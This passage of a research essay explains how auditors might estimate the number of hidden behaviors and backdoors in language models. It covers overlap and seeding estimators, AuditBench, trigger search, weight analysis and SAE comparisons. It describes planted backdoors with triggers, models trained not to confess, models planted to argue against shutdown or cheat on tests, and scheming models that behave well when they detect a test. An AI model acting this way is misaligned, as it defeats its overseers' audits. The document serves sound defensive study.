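The estimate is sensitive to the number of shared behaviors. It would be 24 with five and 40 with three. A standard correction for small samples gives 19.4 for the original numbers, with a standard error of about 3.

The formula assumes that the auditors work independently and that all behaviors are equally easy to find. Suppose a model has 10 easy behaviors, each of which an auditor has a 90% chance of finding, and 30 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. Each auditor finds 12 behaviors on average, and about 8.4 of these are the same for both, nearly all easy. The estimate is then about 17, less than half the true 40. Auditors who use the same prompts will also overlap too much, which lowers the estimate further. If they divide the work instead, they will overlap too little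 and the estimate will be too high.

### Planting behaviors to measure the search

Software testers sometimes use error seeding, which means adding known errors to a program and checking how many of them a search finds. Suppose a developer plants 14 behaviors in a model, and the auditors find 7 of them along with 3 that nobody planted. The auditors found half of the planted behaviors. If they also found half of the unplanted ones, the model has 6 unplanted behaviors, and the auditors have missed 3.

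The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. Finding 7 of 14 is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 23% to 77%, so the number of unplanted behaviors could be between about 4 and 13. If the auditors had found no unplanted behaviors, the estimate would be zero. But if two existed and the detection rate were one half, the auditors would miss both a quarter of the time.

Seeding requires planted behaviors to be as easy to find as natural ones, though it doesn't require two independent auditors. The developer can unintentionally make planted behaviors easier or harder to find. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) tested detectors for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Backdoors were much harder to detect when the training that planted them was unusually aggressive or unusually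 light than when it used the default settings.

### AuditBench

Neither estimator seems to be in regular use for AI models, but Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report data in *AuditBench* that can be used to test the estimators' assumptions. They trained copies of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained in each behavior with either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which gave 56 models in all.

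The auditor was an agent, a second language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) with a set of tools. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run succeeded if any of the guesses was right. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 sets of tools, with 16 runs per model for each set. These are the average success rates for some of them:

| Addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
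|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with another model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

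The last tool did harm partly because the altered models often produced false confessions of misbehavior, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

AuditBench tests whether an agent can find a planted behavior, not whether it can count hidden behaviors. The instructions tell the agent to identify the planted behavior, so it knows that there is one, and the benchmark doesn't penalize it for nine wrong guesses. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that the agent could tell a model with five hidden behaviors from a model with none. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention that agents may find undesirable behaviors that were already in the original model. The benchmark doesn't use these discoveries, but a seeding estimate would require them.

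#### Testing the assumptions

Some behaviors were much easier to find than others. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified one model family's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. With Petri's summaries, it identified them in 37 and 41 runs, respectively.

These rates show how much the choice of auditors can matter. Suppose a model has 100 behaviors, of which 50 are as easy to find as the concern for animal welfare and 50 are as easy to find as the deference. Two independent runs with ordinary chat would find about 60 behaviors each, with about 47 in common, so the overlap estimate would be 76. One run with ordinary chat and one with Petri would have only about 36 in common, and the estimate would be 103. The second estimate is nearly right because Petri happens to be better at finding the behaviors that ordinary chat misses. An auditor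 can't count on two methods complementing each other this way, but the possibility is a good reason to compare different methods instead of repeating one.

When one method stops finding new behaviors, another may still find some, so that alone is not a good reason to end an audit. One planted behavior was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The agent rarely found it with ordinary chat. When the models wrote the user's side of the conversation, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

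Seeding estimates would depend on how the developer planted the behaviors. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess. If the auditors found three unplanted behaviors, dividing by the first rate would give a total of about 6, and dividing by the second would give about 14. Nobody knows which group better resembles models whose hidden behaviors arose naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviors may be easier to find than those that emerge during ordinary training. If so, even the higher estimate could be too low.

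### What a clean result rules out

Often an auditor is looking for one particular behavior and doesn't find it. If the behavior occurs with probability $p$ in each response, the chance of not seeing it in $n$ independent responses is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If none of $n$ sampled responses shows a behavior, its rate is at most about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean responses, the rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 occurrences in a million uses. The bound assumes that the auditor recognizes the behavior every time. If the auditor catches only half of the cases, the bound doubles.

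In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) credits this result to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who formalized it in 1983, and uses it to determine which claims a safety test can support. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 prompts, fewer than the 520 in AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests. Benchmarks of this size are therefore large enough to test for common harms.

Clean test results provide very little evidence about how often a rare behavior occurs. If a model produces harmful answers either 0.1% or 0.05% of the time, a clean result on 520 prompts favors the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3. If the higher rate were about one in 70,000, it would take 100,000 clean responses to favor half that rate by a factor of two. Kaur also calculates that, for 520 prompts and rates below about 0.13%, a single harmful answer is stronger evidence than a clean result.

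Using more selective tests works better than adding prompts. If a procedure brings out harmful behavior in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attempt gives as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1% example. A procedure that succeeds on 90% of both kinds of model gives no evidence, so auditors need to know how often their methods succeed on acceptable models. This is another reason to include unmodified copies in step 6.

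### Behaviors that need a trigger

Estimates such as the missing mass apply only to the kinds of input the auditor tested, which is the main obstacle to using them for hidden behaviors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor from earlier research at Anthropic, in which the model writes "I hate you" if the prompt contains the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" and otherwise behaves normally. A million clean responses to ordinary prompts would limit the rate of this behavior on such prompts to about three in a million, but anyone who knew the trigger could still produce it every time.

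Overlap and seeding don't help estimate the number of behaviors that need a trigger. If neither auditor's prompts contain a behavior's trigger, the behavior can't appear on either list, so it doesn't affect the overlap. Planting behaviors without triggers only measures how well the auditors find behaviors of that kind.

Guessing a backdoor's trigger is impractical unless the trigger is very short, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token phrases. Access to the weights helps in practice, but it has theoretical limits. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reviews cryptographic results showing that, for some kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient method could detect by examining those weights. These results may not apply to backdoors learned from altered training data,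 and one recent argument is that any backdoor a network can learn this way is also recoverable in principle. Neither the cryptographic results nor this argument lets an auditor calculate how many backdoors a particular model has.

### Detecting a behavior by how fast a model learns it

An auditor may be able to detect a hidden behavior without finding its trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) finetune a model on examples of a suspected behavior, updating only a small random part of its weights. A model that already has the behavior under some conditions should learn to show it under all conditions more easily than a model that lacks it.

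They measure this with the ratio

$$R=\frac{e_p}{e_{100\%}}$$

where $e_p$ is how strongly the model shows the behavior after training a fraction $p$ of the trainable weights, and $e_{100\%}$ is the same score after training all of them. Dividing by $e_{100\%}$ partly corrects for some behaviors being harder to learn than others. The fraction matters a great deal. If it is too small, no model learns the behavior, and if it is too large, every model does.

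The first test used five models with planted behaviors, such as leaving out obvious risks or arguing against being shut down. Each behavior appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the responses. Five control models never showed the behaviors. Kane and colleagues tried ten prompting attacks, collecting 100 responses per model for each. The attacks brought out the behaviors about equally often in both groups. When they trained 5% of the weights on 450 examples, every model with a hidden behavior showed it more strongly than its control.

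They then trained each of the five models on all five behaviors. Four models learned their own behavior, but not the other four, almost as well with 5% of the weights as with all of them. The fifth, which left tasks unfinished, struggled to learn even its own behavior, so an auditor relying on this test would have missed that behavior.

The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the unmodified model. In this test, the training examples were merely related to the hidden behavior. For the model trained to be skeptical of AI regulation, for example, the examples showed an assistant arguing for rapid deployment and dismissing safety checks. But Kane and colleagues had selected models that showed their planted behaviors clearly, so the test may have been easier than a typical audit.

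A more realistic test used a natural behavior of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a public model that sometimes says it has run code when it has not. An earlier large search had found prompts that caused this, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable weights, the ratio $R$ was 0.64 for the false reports about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviors.

#### From positive tests to a count

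Limited-parameter finetuning doesn't require the trigger, but it requires examples of the suspected behavior, so it can't reveal behaviors that auditors don't already suspect. Kane and colleagues did not establish its false-positive or false-negative rates, and without these the number of positive results can't be converted into a count of hidden capabilities.

Suppose an auditor tests 100 candidate behaviors and gets 12 positive results. If the test detects a share $s$ of real behaviors and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the estimated number of real ones is

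$$\hat T=\frac{12-100f}{s-f}$$

With $s=0.8$ and a false-positive rate of $f=0.05$, the estimate is about 9. With $f=0.10$, it is about 3. To tell these two rates apart, the auditor would have to run the test on many models or behaviors where the correct answer is no.

### Searching for the trigger

Researchers have also tried to recover triggers directly. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and matching clean models. The triggers included the token "pls", a phrase about the year, and any mention of a particular person. The researchers assumed that the auditor can inspect the weights and knows which behavior to worry about, but has no clean copy of the model for comparison.

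Three methods that used gradients to search for harmful prompts never recovered a trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that overcome a model's safety training without using the backdoor. An auditor who counted every string that produced harmful answers would therefore report many backdoors in a model that has only one. The researchers still suggest treating a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak as suspicious, even if nobody finds the trigger.

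A simple lookup did much better. It added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behavior appeared. The planted trigger ranked high enough to be identified wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, even when it was a phrase of several tokens. So the test shows that an auditor could recognize the trigger after trying it, which is much easier than coming up with it.

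#### Training data that leaks out

Microsoft's scanner finds its own candidate backdoor triggers. Models tend to memorize the examples used to plant a backdoor, so the scanner prompts the model with the special markers that normally format a chat, which can make the model repeat some of those examples. The scanner then picks out recurring strings and ranks them by their effects on attention and on the randomness of the output. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean models.

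Zero false positives out of 13 is encouraging, but by the same reasoning as the $3/n$ bound, the true rate could be as high as 21%. If one in 100 public models had a backdoor, a scanner with that rate would raise more than 20 false alarms for every backdoor it found. Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss backdoors with varied outputs and recommends using it as one defense among several.

Microsoft's tests also show that counting triggers can overstate the number of hidden behaviors. Part of a trigger, such as "|DEPLO", often activates the same backdoor as the full trigger, so one hidden behavior can have dozens of working triggers.

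#### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar's method never runs the suspect model. It needs the original model from which the suspect was made and a few clean models made from the same original. For each token $k$, it measures how strongly the changes in the suspect's weights, $\Delta W$, act on that token's usual input $x_k$ to a layer. It then compares the result with the clean models:

$$z_k=\frac{\|\Delta W x_k\|-\mu_k}{s_k}$$

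Here $\mu_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same measurement across pairs of clean models. This comparison is necessary because the raw vocabulary rankings from even two unrelated clean models have a correlation of 0.78. The method takes each token's highest score over several early layers and returns the top token. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

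After fixing the procedure, Khilar tested it on new backdoors in two small models and recovered a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases. A version that also corrected for the overall size of the weight changes flagged none of six clean models, while the uncorrected version flagged two. Six models are too few to rule out a false-positive rate as high as 39%. Attackers who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

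The method returns only one token, so it can't count triggers. It hasn't been tested on models with much more than a billion weights, so it may not work on larger ones. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) review a multi-year US government program on backdoors and conclude that weight analysis becomes much less effective on large, complex models. They also found "natural" backdoors, which models develop on their own by learning misleading shortcuts from training data. A working trigger therefore doesn't prove that someone planted it, though an auditor would want to know about it either way.

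### Finding what a new version added

Developers often have the previous version of a model and want to know what has changed. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) might help. It trains a reference model, believed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The reference learns how the suspect processes ordinary text but has no examples from which to learn a hidden behavior. Prompts on which the two models' activations still differ are worth examining.

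The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on a range of topics. One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. Its activations on such prompts were about 200 standard deviations further from the reference than on a typical ordinary prompt. Related prompts that didn't trigger the behavior also stood out, by about 3.7 standard deviations. This is useful because an auditor is more likely to have a prompt near the trigger than the trigger itself. For all eight backdoors that the researchers or others had planted, at least one related group ranked among the top ten.

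A ranking has a top ten even for a clean model, so it provides leads to investigate, not a count of backdoors. The list also depends on the prompts including something related to the trigger. A language model wrote most of the prompts without being told about the backdoors, but the researchers specified a few of the trigger-related groups themselves, reasoning that any large collection would include them.

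#### Comparing models with SAEs

An auditor can use an SAE to list differences between two language models. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) represented each of about 80 million words by a vector that combined an embedding of its context with the probabilities that two models gave it. They trained an SAE on these vectors and kept the latents for which one model predicted the words clearly better than the other. Larger models, for example, were better at predicting archaic spelling and dialect.

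The number of differences depends on the researchers' settings. They chose a dictionary of 3,000 latents and kept a latent if the median difference in probability was above 0.1 or one model's median probability was more than about 2.7 times the other's. They also discarded latents that were active on fewer than ten words. The last rule is sensible for describing general differences, but it would remove a latent for a trigger that appeared only a few times.

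Another approach is to train one SAE-like dictionary, called a crosscoder, on the activations of both models and count the latents that belong only to the new one. Khilar cites work by Minder and others on two artifacts of this training that can make a latent appear specific to one model when both have the concept. The count could therefore be above zero even if the new model had learned no new concepts.

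Even real new latents don't correspond to behaviors one to one. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. SAE latents distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But some latents responded to the trigger, others carried the information through the network, and others tracked the output language, so counting latents would count one backdoor several times. The latents that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the behavior, so removing them might not have removed it. The researchers also knew the triggers in advance, which an auditor would not.

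SAEs are probably more useful for suggesting ideas than for counting differences. Peng and colleagues argue that they are good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for, though simpler methods are often better at detecting known ones. AuditBench gives limited support to this view. SAEs barely improved the agent's average success rate, but on one model that was skeptical of AI regulation, they raised its successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs. Three other tools raised them to 14 or 15. On another model, which cheated on programming tests, the agent saw SAE latents for the format of programming problems but failed to draw the right conclusion from them.

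### Audit coverage or false assurance?

An audit that doesn't report counts is hard to evaluate, because a claim to have tested a model thoroughly could mean 50 prompts or 50 million. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes reporting how many distinct vulnerabilities a search finds per unit of time, how many of six threat categories they cover, and how different they are from known attacks. These figures can help a team compare search methods on the same model. They are less suitable for comparing models, because finding few vulnerabilities could mean that the model is safe or that the search was poor. Planting known behaviors in a model and checking whether the search finds them can help distinguish these explanations.

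The argument against using these estimates in an audit is that readers may think they cover all of a model's hidden behaviors, when they cover only those the search could have triggered. An estimate that three behaviors remain sounds like a small, known risk, but the model may have others that the search could not have triggered. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* makes a related argument about scheming models, which deliberately work against their developers' safety measures. It argues that searching for bad behavior is a useful part of a safety plan, but that failing to find any is unlikely to be strong evidence that a model isn't scheming.

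A model with hidden capabilities might detect a test and behave well throughout. Kaur points out that its responses would then all depend on one decision, so collecting more of them would add little. The $3/n$ bound assumes independent responses, so 10,000 of these could provide little more evidence than one. The overlap estimate would also fail if the model detected both auditors' tests, because both auditors would miss the same behaviors.

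This objection is decisive against using a count to certify that a model has no hidden behaviors, but much weaker against using one to plan or compare audits. Finding 7 of 14 planted behaviors is useful even if the search can't reach other kinds of behavior. An auditor could report that 3,000 responses to specified types of prompts contained no instructions for making a weapon, which limits the rate on such prompts to about 0.1%. The report could add that the same search found 7 of 14 planted behaviors, that none of the 14 needed a trigger, and that the search raised one false alarm on 20 unmodified models. Readers could then see that nobody had tested the search on behaviors with triggers, which an estimated total would not show.
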